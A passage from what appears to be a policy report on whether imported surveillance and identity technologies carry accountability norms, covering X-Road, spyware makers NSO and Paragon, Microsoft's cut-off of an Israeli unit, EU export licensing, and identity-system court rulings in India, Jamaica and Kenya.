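The address example shows the cross-border problem. If an official in Helsinki looked up an Estonian's address without good reason, both logs would record the Finnish agency's request, but Finland would decide whether to discipline the official, under Finnish rules.

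Hardy's interviewees didn't expect the software to settle such matters. One, from an Estonian digital company, said that "the X-Road itself is just the layer connecting the databases" and that countries could add their own local solutions. A Finnish official wanted to match Estonia's level of service without copying its system.

Hardy argues that Estonia promotes X-Road largely for diplomatic reasons. Linking with Nordic neighbours strengthens its claim to be a Nordic country. It also gives Estonia a working cross-border model to show the European Union before it settles on another one. Estonia therefore has more reason to count adoptions than to ask what adopters do with their logs.

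The study is limited evidence on accountability. Its interviews concern cooperation and trust, not whether officials in Finland or Iceland misuse data less because of X-Road. Hardy also lived in Estonia for about two years and acknowledges that participants often spoke with great pride. The interviews do show that shared software left legal and practical differences in place, even between friendly governments.

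### Finland, Piauí, Cambodia and Azerbaijan

In *Improving Knowledge Transfer Processes of e-Governance Competence* (2016), Välba examined how Estonia passes on its methods through the experience of the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit that advises governments abroad. The academy has found that partner countries usually lack a register of databases and the necessary legal acts, which advisers regard as prerequisites. Adopters therefore tend to receive the data exchange before the institutions that would make its logs useful.

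| | Can people see who viewed their data? | Who can audit? | Known penalties for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Yes, for 22 databases | Data Protection Inspectorate, Chancellor of Justice | Fines, and agencies cut off from a register |
| Finland | In some services, such as health | Data Protection Ombudsman | Court fines for police officers, in a case unrelated to X-Road |
| Piauí | No public evidence | Brazil's national data protection authority | No public evidence |
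| Cambodia | No public evidence | No general data protection regulator as of 2025 | No public evidence |
| Azerbaijan | No public evidence | A ministry, not an independent regulator | No public evidence |

Even where there is no public evidence of a penalty, an agency may have disciplined an official quietly. But a penalty that nobody hears about does little to deter other officials or reassure the public.

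Finland's accountability for access to personal records has its own history. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had failed to protect the private life of a nurse with HIV who suspected colleagues of reading her patient file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations, and identified the department rather than the person. An X-Road log that reliably identifies only an organisation would have left her with much the same problem. Finnish courts later fined police officers who had looked up the death of the skier Mika Myllylä in police files without a work reason. The court ruling came years before Finland introduced its X-Road service in 2017, so crediting X-Road for Finnish oversight would mistake a characteristic of a country that chose the system for an effect of the system.

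Piauí, a state in north-eastern Brazil, adopted X-Road after its governor saw the system on a visit to Estonia. X-Road's *Scaling interoperability across levels of governance and states in Brazil* reports that within six months the state had a working exchange and a citizen portal that connected more than ten organisations. This is the supplier's account, and its main source on Brazil is the head of product development at X-Via, the local technology partner. It claims that traceable data flows safeguard citizens' rights, but it doesn't mention any audit or penalty in Piauí, or any resident there who has seen an access record. Brazil's data protection authority can order a state agency to stop using data but cannot fine it.

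The same account is more convincing where it reports setbacks, since a supplier has little reason to invent them. The Brazilian state of Amapá dropped the system after its political priorities changed. In Mato Grosso, an early adopter, some users questioned whether they needed the security layers, because direct connections between databases are faster. Projects in the Mexican states of Querétaro and Quintana Roo stalled when political support weakened. In these places the exchange has struggled to pass the third check, that it lasts, and any accountability that relied on its logs would be just as fragile.

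Cambodia's version, CamDX, has supported online business registration since 2020. The government was still drafting a general data protection law in 2025, so the exchange ran for at least five years without a data protection authority like Estonia's. If an official passed an entrepreneur's details to a competitor, the logs might show which agency had requested them, but the entrepreneur would have no obvious way to see those logs and no regulator that could demand them.

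Hardy suggests that Azerbaijan may be X-Road's most controversial user. Freedom House rates the country "not free", and the Estonian government helped it develop a system similar to X-Road. If that system keeps logs as X-Road does, Azerbaijani agencies hold detailed evidence of their own queries. A journalist in Baku who suspected that officials had looked up her family would have to ask those agencies to check their logs and rely on them to answer honestly.

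## Can a supplier enforce its limits after the sale?

Anyone can download the code of X-Road or MOSIP, so the developers cannot cut off a government that misuses it. Companies that sell spyware, traffic inspection equipment or cloud storage usually keep more control, because they can stop updates, end a licence or close an account. Several have done so since 2021, but generally only after others had exposed the misuse, and often too late to help the people under surveillance.

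### What enforcement requires

Suppose a police force licenses spyware under a contract that forbids spying on journalists, then uses it to read a reporter's messages. The supplier can't enforce the clause unless it knows what the police did, which is hard to find out if the only record of their targets is on a police server.

The supplier also needs a way to stop misuse. A company that delivers spyware from its own servers can shut off a customer's access within minutes, but one that sold equipment outright may only be able to withhold updates and spare parts.

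Finally, the supplier needs a reason to enforce its limits, because it will lose the customer's fees and other police forces may turn to a less strict vendor. A lawsuit, a trade sanction or angry employees can make inaction worse for the supplier than losing that business.

The clause has no effect unless the supplier has all three. A company with little reason to enforce the clause also has little reason to check for violations, and if it never checks, it can truthfully say that it did not know of any.

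### Pegasus and American phone numbers

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone and camera. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*, NSO reported 60 customers, all state agencies, in 40 countries.

NSO has said for years that its Pegasus spyware cannot target phone numbers with the US country code, +1. When WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 hacking campaign, NSO's lawyer named one exception at trial, a version specially configured for a demonstration to US agencies, according to TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*.

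A filing in the case is consistent with the claim. It gives locations for 1,223 targets of the 2019 campaign, including 456 in Mexico and one in the United States, The Record reports. This does not prove that the block worked, because the filing lists locations rather than phone numbers, and NSO's customers may have had little interest in people in America.

The block also doesn't protect Americans who use foreign phone numbers. In 2021 Reuters reported that Pegasus had infected the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were using foreign numbers and worked in Uganda or on Ugandan affairs.

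### What protects a journalist from Pegasus?

Journalists have to rely on NSO's contracts for protection against misuse of Pegasus. Customers promise to use it only against serious crime and terrorism, and not to target anyone for their political opinions or for lawfully exercising their rights. An authority independent of the user, such as a court, has to approve each use. NSO may suspend or end a customer's access for a serious breach or for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

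NSO has used that power. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* counts 39 reports of misuse since January 2021, 19 investigations and six customers whose contracts NSO ended. The WhatsApp case revealed that NSO had cut off 10 government customers for abuse, a figure that probably covers a longer period. Either number is substantial for a company with about 60 customers.

But NSO rarely discovered the misuse itself. By its own account, the "vast majority" of recent allegations came from outside the company, including from the press and human rights groups. NSO credits its compliance programme for a fall in reports of misuse, but reports would also fall if outsiders had become worse at detecting Pegasus. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) points out that NSO's newest transparency report, published in January 2026, no longer gives figures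 for customers rejected, investigated or cut off.

NSO says it depends on outsiders because it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see in real time whom customers target. Sworn testimony weakens that explanation. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports that executives described customers as playing only a small part in installing the spyware. NSO also routed its attacks through anonymous phone numbers and servers. According to Courthouse News, its head of research and development testified that the goal was "the deniability of the customer, which includes the deniability of the company".

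A company that delivers spyware to a phone may not know that the phone belongs to a reporter, but it could record the numbers it targets and check them when a complaint arrives. NSO's lack of knowledge therefore seems to be partly a design choice.

NSO has also undercut one of its own rules. The 2023 report lists a ban on targeting foreign officials among its contract terms. But according to The Record's *Government and military officials fair targets of Pegasus spyware in all cases*, the company argued in a court filing that its customers may appropriately target any high-ranking government or military official. A customer who read both documents would have little reason to take the ban seriously.

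### Why the American limit held better

A supplier can enforce limits by country through software that reads a phone number's country code before an attack starts. But a Mexican phone number doesn't show whether its owner is a reporter or a drug trafficker, and Mexican police have a legitimate need to target the trafficker. The spyware company NSO wrote in 2021 that it had not yet determined whether technology could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. It could block a list of journalists' numbers, but journalists would first have to give the company their private numbers.

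The other part is that the United States has more power over NSO than a Mexican reporter does, since the reporter has nothing to offer the company and little to threaten it with. The United States can do NSO great harm, and it put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2021. It is also a market that NSO wants to enter. In January 2024, the company's Washington lawyers sent the 2023 report to a congressional staff member.

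NSO could do more to enforce its limits, despite the technical difficulty. According to the 2023 report, riskier customers may face on-site audits and caps on the number of installations. An auditor who compared targets with case files could find a reporter targeted alongside traffickers. NSO does not report how many on-site audits it has carried out.

Meta was able to hurt NSO through the courts. Just Security reports that a US court found NSO liable under federal and Californian hacking laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. A judge later barred the company from using its spyware on WhatsApp, noting that there was "no dispute that the conduct is ongoing", according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

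The injunction protects WhatsApp, but Pegasus can infect phones in other ways. In September 2026, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed its first Pegasus infection of the year. It was part of the wave of spyware attacks on Serbian activists (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). A month later, *Targeting Democracy* (Citizen Lab, 2026) reported that Pegasus had also infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports the student protest movement. NSO's contracts are supposed to protect people like him, but outside researchers had to discover the breach.

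### Who ended Paragon's contract with Italy?

Paragon Solutions, another spyware maker founded in Israel, has presented itself as more responsible than its predecessors. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified roughly 90 people that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had targeted them. One was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* recounts that Fanpage had sent a journalist undercover into the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, where members sang fascist songs and gave fascist salutes. Other targets worked for Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea.

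Within a week, on 6 February, *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025) reported that Paragon had ended the contract. In June, COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's secret services, found instead that the services had paused their use of Graphite and then decided to terminate the contract themselves.

Paragon replied that it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it ended the contract because Italy declined. The offer involved checking the Graphite platforms' system logs, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*. Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025) reports that COPASIR denied knowing of the offer. Sources quoted by the news agency ANSA said that the decision to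 end the contract was mutual and that giving Paragon access to the logs would have exposed sensitive data, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*.

The accounts disagree about who ended the contract, but they agree that Paragon could not read the logs without its customer's consent. Those logs might have shown whether there was misuse. If Paragon's account is right, it treated the customer's refusal to give access as grounds for termination and did not need to prove misuse. That is a sensible rule for a supplier that cannot see what its customers do, because it gives an honest customer a reason to open its logs.

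The threat works only once, however, and after the contract ended Paragon had no other way to press Italy for the logs. COPASIR concluded that the services had lawfully monitored the activists over irregular immigration and national security, and found no evidence that they had spied on Cancellato. Ciro Pellegrino, who leads Fanpage's Naples coverage, then learned that someone had put spyware on his phone too. Italian prosecutors later confirmed that Cancellato and the activists had been targeted, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The government denies any involvement in hacking Cancellato.

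Paragon could afford to lose Italy's business. American investors now own the company, and it has a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy*. A reputation for responsibility in the American market is probably worth more to Paragon than its Italian contracts.

### An Israeli military unit on Microsoft's servers

A cloud provider has more power to enforce its limits than a spyware vendor, because the customer's data and programs are on the provider's machines. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

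Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The services included some cloud storage and AI tools. A few months earlier, Microsoft had said that it found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by the American Quaker organisation AFSC, calls the decision a reversal.

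Microsoft had the calls on its servers but says it never looked at them. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, Smith said the review relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Not reading customers' files is itself a privacy norm, since few customers would use a cloud whose owner read them. A provider that follows this norm can see how much a customer stores and which services it buys, but has to infer how the customer uses them.

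Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services 50 days after the *Guardian*'s report. The unit seems to have moved the recorded calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the report, and intelligence sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to a *Guardian* extract carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The unit therefore probably lost no recordings as a result of the cut-off.

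The company kept the rest of its Israeli government business, including its cybersecurity work. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups wrote to ask it to suspend any other business that contributed to grave abuses by the military and other state bodies.

Press coverage gave Microsoft the information it acted on and part of its reason to act. Its own staff gave it another reason. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's role in the war. Unit 8200 could offer Microsoft revenue, but the dispute was damaging the company's reputation and alienating some of its engineers.

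### The clauses in the Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon may have given up the means of enforcement before they had anything to enforce. In 2021 they signed a contract called Project Nimbus to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Leaked finance ministry documents, on which the *Guardian* and its two partners reported in October 2025, describe unusual terms:

- The companies may not restrict how government agencies, security services and military units use the cloud.
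- They may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access, even if it violates their terms of use, according to The Jerusalem Post.
- If a foreign court secretly orders them to hand over Israeli data, they have to tip off Israel with a coded payment whose amount identifies the country.

Israeli officials drafting the contract anticipated legal challenges over the technology's use in the West Bank and Gaza, according to the +972 article republished on dicorinto.it. They appear to have understood that a supplier's promise to enforce its terms is a risk for the customer, and to have removed that risk through negotiation.

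Both companies' cloud businesses deny evading any legal obligation, according to the *Guardian* extract carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The denial addresses the allegation about coded payments better than the one about suspension, because a company can lawfully agree never to cut off a customer. Google has said on other occasions that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That could also be true, since the terms may apply even if the contract removes the usual penalty for breaking them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reports that it asked both companies how they were meeting their human rights commitments and that neither gave a substantive answer.

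If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, it chose a supplier that had reportedly promised not to cut Israel off. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented on the plan, and it is not known whether Nimbus would cover such storage. But customers who expect a supplier to object to what they do have an incentive to choose the one with the weakest limits. The same selection problem makes strict terms look more effective than they are, because some of the worst customers never sign them.

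### How a trade listing changed Sandvine

The US government forced Sandvine, the Canadian maker of traffic inspection equipment, to change far more than Microsoft or Paragon did. In February 2024 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said customers had used Sandvine's products for mass web monitoring and censorship and to target activists and dissidents.

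A company on the list cannot receive American goods and technology without a special licence, which the department will probably refuse. That threatens the whole business of a network equipment maker. Sandvine replaced its leadership and restructured, and its investors led the change of ownership and board, according to Access Now's *Proceed with caution*. It left 32 non-democratic countries and began leaving 24 more, with a deadline of the end of 2025. The department removed Sandvine from the list in October 2024, eight months after adding it. Sandvine (2024) described its new strategy as "democracy-only".

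Sandvine's case is the clearest evidence that outside pressure can give a supplier a reason to act. Losing American components led the company to leave 56 countries within months, which no single customer's misuse had done. CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms* reports that a department official presented the case as an example of how the list can shape corporate behaviour.

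The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the commitments but objected that the government should not delist a company based on promises in a press release. The department delisted the company while 24 of the 56 exits were still incomplete, and so gave up its strongest means of pressure early.

A supplier's equipment can also stay in place after the supplier leaves a country. Some of Sandvine's reportedly remained in Pakistan's national firewall. When Sandvine left, it stopped providing support and updates, and so lost any influence it had over the people running the machines.

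### Export licences in the European Union

Governments can also try to prevent the sale. The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), in force since September 2021, covers products with both civilian and military uses. It has special rules for cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. An export works as follows:

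1. The company checks whether its product is on the EU control list, which includes phone interception systems and intrusion software such as spyware. If so, it needs a licence.
2. A product that is not on the list, such as some facial recognition software, still needs a licence if it is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A company whose own checks reveal such a use has to notify the authorities.
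3. The national authority decides. It has to take account of human rights in the destination, under common EU rules that call for refusal where there is a clear risk of internal repression.
4. The Commission publishes totals for the whole EU each year.

The second step relies on a company to volunteer information that could lose it a sale. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out that the regulation does not compel exporters to search for risks.

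The latest figures are for 2024, from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026):

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-surveillance licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Refusals | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 6% | 4% |

Of the 320 applications in 2024, which named 71 destinations, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems and 18 for intrusion software. A low refusal rate does not by itself show that authorities are careless, because companies may not apply where they expect a refusal. But readers cannot confirm from the published data that authorities are careful, because the Commission lists products and destinations separately. A reader can learn that a country was among the 71 but not whether it was to receive spyware or a forensic tool. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that combined figures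 could identify individual exporters.

Licensing records from Bulgaria are less reassuring. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained documents showing that between 2018 and 2023 the government licensed Circles, a surveillance company in the same group as NSO, to export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The documents do not show whether Circles delivered anything, and some of the licences predate the 2021 regulation. Bulgaria's economy minister said the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses". The Commission replied that member states alone are responsible for licensing decisions.

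Each Bulgarian licence was valid for one year. A government could therefore keep some control after the sale by refusing the next licence if a customer has misused the last delivery, but it would need to learn of the misuse. The European Commission has begun evaluating the regulation, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

### Who found the misuse?

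| Supplier | Who exposed the misuse | Pressure on the supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO | WhatsApp, researchers, journalists | Lawsuits, US blacklist | 10 customers cut off, new infections in 2026 |
| Paragon | WhatsApp | Publicity, its image as a responsible vendor | Contract over, logs never opened to Paragon |
| Microsoft | Journalists | Press, staff protests | Some services disabled after the data had moved |
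| Google and Amazon | No confirmed misuse under Nimbus | Press, rights groups | No reported restriction |
| Sandvine | Researchers and journalists | US trade listing | 32 countries left, some equipment still in use |

Outsiders exposed the misuse in all four documented cases. Public cases overstate the share of misuse that outsiders expose, because a supplier that catches a customer and quietly ends the contract seldom announces it. NSO's count of allegations is less affected by this bias because it includes those the company received from any source, and the vast majority still came from outsiders.

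The outsiders also had unusual access. WhatsApp ran the service that carried the spyware, and an intern there was the first to notice suspicious messages in 2019. Citizen Lab can examine an infected phone if its owner hands it over. The *Guardian* had sources inside Israeli intelligence. When a police camera matches someone's face against a watch list, that person has no infected phone to hand over and may never suspect it happened.

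All the suppliers except perhaps Google and Amazon had some means to act well before they used it. Publicity or a sanction prompted them to act, so a supplier's ability to cut off a customer is a poor guide to whether it will. The same is true of companies that host AI assistants, which have at least as much technical control as Microsoft had over Unit 8200's storage.

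## Do laws and court rulings carry rights norms further than technology does?

Most of the suppliers that enforced their limits did so under pressure from a court, a government or the press. This fits a rival explanation, that rights norms spread through law and argument regardless of what equipment a government buys. Judges can adopt the reasoning of foreign courts, and parliaments can copy foreign statutes, without importing any technology.

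Legal norms have spread to far more countries than any privacy-protecting product has. But a law or legal argument borrowed from another country protects people only where someone local can use it against the state, and it works best before the state has built its digital system.

### A losing argument from India succeeds in Jamaica

In September 2018, five judges of India's Supreme Court ruled on the Aadhaar identity system. Justice A.K. Sikri's majority judgment upheld most of the scheme, and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented, according to *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* (People's Archive of Rural India).

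Both applied a proportionality test. A measure that restricts a right must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable means of reaching it. There must be no less restrictive measure that would work equally well, and the harm to the people affected must not be disproportionate. Chandrachud accepted the goal of getting welfare benefits to the right people. He objected to the means:

- The state had not shown that less intrusive methods than biometric checks would fail.
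- If every agency stores the same number, it can link records that used to be separate and build a profile of a person.
- Biometric data is compromised forever once it leaks, yet the law gave people no way to opt out.
- The system had excluded people who were entitled to benefits, and their rights should not depend on an algorithm's probabilities.
- No independent regulator supervised the agency that ran Aadhaar.

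His opinion had no effect on Aadhaar, but less than four weeks later a Jamaican court began hearing a challenge to a similar law. Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 required every citizen and resident to register, and made refusal a crime. People would have needed their number or card to get goods and services from public bodies. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, supported a national identity system but argued that this one violated constitutional rights. The attorney general called parts of his claim "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right". She also said the claim was premature, because the act was not yet in force and a data protection law was still to come.

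In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), the Supreme Court of Jamaica rejected both objections. Greaves reports in *Jamaican government to review Supreme Court ruling on NIDS* that the court ruled the whole act null and void. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes quoted Chandrachud at length on biometrics, and wrote that the Indian majority did not seem to fully understand what algorithms could infer from combined data. Justice David Batts outlined Chandrachud's dissent in detail because it was "so reflective of my own views".

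Bar and Bench's *The Afterlife of the Aadhaar Dissent* presents the case as part of a "global migration of ideas". That is fair, but the dissent may not have decided the outcome. An opinion article in ThePrint describes the Jamaican system as nearly the same as Aadhaar in structure, while Sykes listed more than a dozen differences, nearly all of which made Jamaica's law harsher:

| | Aadhaar, as the Indian majority upheld it | Jamaica's 2017 act |
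|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Voluntary, though tied to welfare benefits | Compulsory for everyone |
| Children | Parents consent, and the child can leave at adulthood | Parents have to register them, with no way out |
| Organisations that check an identity | No access to the database | Access to the database |
| Other proof of identity | Accepted if a person has no number or the match fails | No such provision |
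| Government records | Stay in separate databases | Linked through one number |

Batts wrote that the Indian court's version of the proportionality test would have led to the same result as the Canadian version he used. Jamaica's act might therefore have failed even without Chandrachud's dissent.

Chandrachud's dissent probably mattered most on oversight. The majority in the Indian case had accepted the existing supervision of Aadhaar, but Sykes preferred the dissent's view that an independent body must monitor the agency that holds the data. Jamaica's act provided for no such body.

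Parliament passed a replacement in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary and created an inspectorate to oversee the new identification authority. The 2017 act's long title had included collecting statistics on people's "social, economic and general activities", which Sykes had treated as a sign that the state could profile them. The long title of the Parliament of Jamaica's *The National Identification and Registration Act, 2021* (2021) mentions only an authority, an identification system and "connected matters". The government had dropped a stated purpose that the court had criticised, although a title does not prevent profiling.

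The norm had passed from an Indian opinion into a Jamaican statute without any Indian technology, but it still needed Jamaican institutions. The country's 2011 charter of rights explicitly protects privacy and lets people sue over a violation that is only "likely", so Robinson could sue before the system started. Jamaicans for Justice, a rights group that supported the idea of a national system, called the ruling a chance to redraft the law.

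### Kenya's government kept coming back

Kenya's central identity system was already collecting data when it came before the courts. Mutung'u and Satar (2020) explain in *Huduma Namba Judgement Summary* that an amendment of December 2018 created the system to hold all government identity records. It became known as Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* warned that the system would leave millions of residents without a national ID and give the government sweeping surveillance powers.

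Three groups of petitioners went to court in January 2019, and in April the judges let the project continue in part. Tens of millions of people had registered by the time the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). According to the case summary published by Kenya Law, the court found that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates to identify people was intrusive and unnecessary. It did not reject the idea of a central database, but it ruled that the state should not go ahead without a comprehensive regulatory framework.

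The government responded with new regulations. In October 2020 the Nubian Rights Forum and other groups said that the regulations violated the court's orders and would exclude millions, according to Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Kenya* (2020). The legal aid organisation Namati reports that the government claimed to have met the court's requirements and announced that it was moving ahead.

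In October 2021 the High Court quashed the decision to roll out the cards because officials had not first assessed the risks to personal data, which Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 required. A new government launched a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that had brought the 2021 case, challenged Maisha Namba over the same kind of assessment. A judge suspended the rollout that December, but it resumed early in 2024.

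The Kenyan rulings delayed the state's plan for a central identity system and made the state write rules, but it never gave up the plan. The ruling on DNA and GPS data went further, though it depended partly on the lack of a law that specifically authorised the collection, so parliament could try to pass one. The Kenyan judges also had a harder task than the Jamaican judges, who ruled before anybody had registered under Jamaica's act. Kenyan officials had already collected data, and a ruling could not undo that.

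### The Brussels Effect and the Beijing Effect

The Kenyan act that defeated the 2020 rollout borrows heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence over rules elsewhere the "Brussels Effect". Erie and Streinz (2021), in *The Beijing Effect*, summarise her conditions for it. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other places. It must regulate something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. Companies must also prefer to apply one set of rules to all their customers.

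The GDPR covers the personal data of people in Europe even when a company processes it elsewhere, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. A company that has to comply in Europe may find it simplest to comply everywhere, but Facebook's response shows the limits of this incentive. It first moved 1.5 billion users outside Europe beyond the regulation's reach. It later offered them settings that complied with the GDPR, but users had to turn them on.

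Governments also copy European rules for their own reasons. CEPA cites shared concerns about privacy and the wish to keep data flowing to and from Europe. Albania, which wants to join the EU, passed a law in December 2024 that explicitly follows the GDPR.

Erie and Streinz agree with Bradford that companies are unlikely to adopt Chinese data rules worldwide, since they can follow those rules in China and other rules elsewhere. The "Beijing Effect" they describe works instead through governments that imitate China's principle of "data sovereignty", meaning state control over data, and through Chinese companies that help set technical standards and build the networks and data centres other countries depend on. Erie and Streinz put more weight on demand from the buyers than on pressure from China.

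| | Brussels Effect | Beijing Effect |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Rules that protect personal data | State control over data |
| How companies spread it | They apply EU rules elsewhere to avoid running separate systems | They supply networks, cameras and data centres |
| Why governments want it | Privacy, trade with Europe | Security, public order, economic growth |
| What could weaken it | Compliance becomes so costly that companies split their products | Buyers find that the supplier can reach their data |

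Both effects can operate in one country, because a government can restrict what companies do with personal data while leaving its own agencies free. China's rules come close to this, as they target misuse by companies and criminals but place few limits on the state. The two effects conflict on whether an independent body can stop the police or an intelligence service from using the data.

### Pakistan wanted control before it bought the network

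Erie and Streinz tested their theory with interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. Huawei had supplied about 10,000 cameras for Lahore under an $84.7 million contract. The system was meant for policing and traffic control, but the military and intelligence services began using such networks too. Huawei also powered the exchange in Islamabad through which Pakistan's internet traffic was supposed to pass.

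Pakistan had no general data protection law at the time. The first draft of a bill, in 2018, exempted government bodies. A later version dropped that exemption but waived the consent requirement for officials carrying out a function under any law. Such a bill could resemble European law in its rules for banks but change little for the police.

This fits the Beijing Effect, but selection explains much of it, because Pakistan's government already wanted to monitor and block online communication. A 1996 telecommunications law let it monitor digital communications. In 2012, three years before China and Pakistan launched their economic corridor, it asked for bids to build a national website-blocking system. Activists persuaded five leading technology companies not to supply the system, but a Canadian company eventually provided a modified version. Erie and Streinz describe Chinese infrastructure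 as speeding up a convergence between the two countries, and reject the idea that China imposed its model. A single case cannot show how much the infrastructure added.

They also think data sovereignty is an illusion for most developing countries, because Chinese suppliers may have to share data with Beijing. Their evidence of such intrusion in Pakistan is circumstantial, and they acknowledge that Chinese control is not inevitable. Pakistan's telecoms regulator banned TikTok in October 2020 and lifted the ban 11 days later, which local lawyers attributed to domestic politics.

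Legal argument carried privacy norms from India to Jamaica, but courts can import restrictive norms such as censorship just as easily. In a 2012 case about blasphemous content online, Pakistan's Lahore High Court suggested that the government look to the laws of other Islamic countries and of China.

### How many data protection laws have a working regulator?

The main objection to the legal explanation is that many states copy data protection laws without enforcing them. The number of laws is a poor guide to how many people they protect. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries with such laws by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries a year were added over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts comprehensive laws and has a lower figure of 144 countries (Apacible-Bernardo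 and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of countries with a working, independent regulator. Compiling one would require judging whether each agency could investigate a ministry and whether the ministry would obey. In Azerbaijan the regulator is itself a ministry, and in Serbia the police installed their cameras despite the commissioner's objections.

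Enforcement often starts years after a law passes. India adopted its data protection act in 2023 but did not issue the rules to bring it into force until 2025. Ecuador passed its law in 2021 and Indonesia in 2022, but both have only recently introduced agencies to enforce them, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. Greenleaf (2025) concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that improving existing laws has become more important than passing laws in countries that have none.

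The objection is right about most of what citizens can expect in a law's first years, but even a weakly enforced law gives them grounds to sue, provided that the courts are independent. Kenya's act was less than two years old when the Katiba Institute used it to stop the Huduma Namba cards. If an administrator switches off a consent screen in an identity platform, the software gives citizens no comparable way to challenge the decision.

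### Law and technology need each other

Law has spread rights norms to more countries than technology has. It can also bind the officials who control a system's settings, but it is much less effective at revealing what they do. Sykes pointed out that misuse of data is often discovered only by accident or through a whistleblower, because copying a record leaves the original in place.

Design can make a legal rule easier to follow and to check. The Jamaican court objected, among other things, that the 2017 act gave outside organisations access to the database when they only needed to verify someone's identity. A system that answers identity checks with a yes or no, as MOSIP can, would remove the need for that access. A signed log, like X-Road's, would give an inspector evidence of who had requested a check. Jamaica's parliament could require both, and the inspectorate could test whether the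 authority had switched them on.

Law and technology can also work against each other. A government that has already paid for a central database has a reason to write its privacy law to fit the database, as Kenya's did with its 2020 regulations. Robinson had the advantage of suing before Jamaica's system was built, when changing the design would have required little more than redrafting the act.

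## What can a government change in an AI assistant that the supplier still runs?

A government usually runs imported cameras, identity platforms and data exchanges on its own machines, so its administrators can change their settings. A hosted AI assistant runs on its supplier's servers, and the government reaches it over a network. A ministry therefore cannot delete a trained refusal from the hosted model the way it can delete the consent screen from MOSIP.

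A government can change much of what the assistant tells residents. It can give the model instructions, filter its answers and choose the documents it works from. With the supplier's help, it can also adjust the model itself. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has promised limits on such changes. But its promises to present facts in a balanced way and to show when something has been left out cover only its own consumer products, so they probably wouldn't apply to an assistant built for a government.

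### From a question to an answer

Suppose a labour ministry offers residents an assistant that runs on a model the supplier hosts. A construction worker who hasn't been paid for two months asks whether he may go on strike. The assistant's answer depends on the model's training, any fine-tuning, the standing instructions, the filters and the servers.

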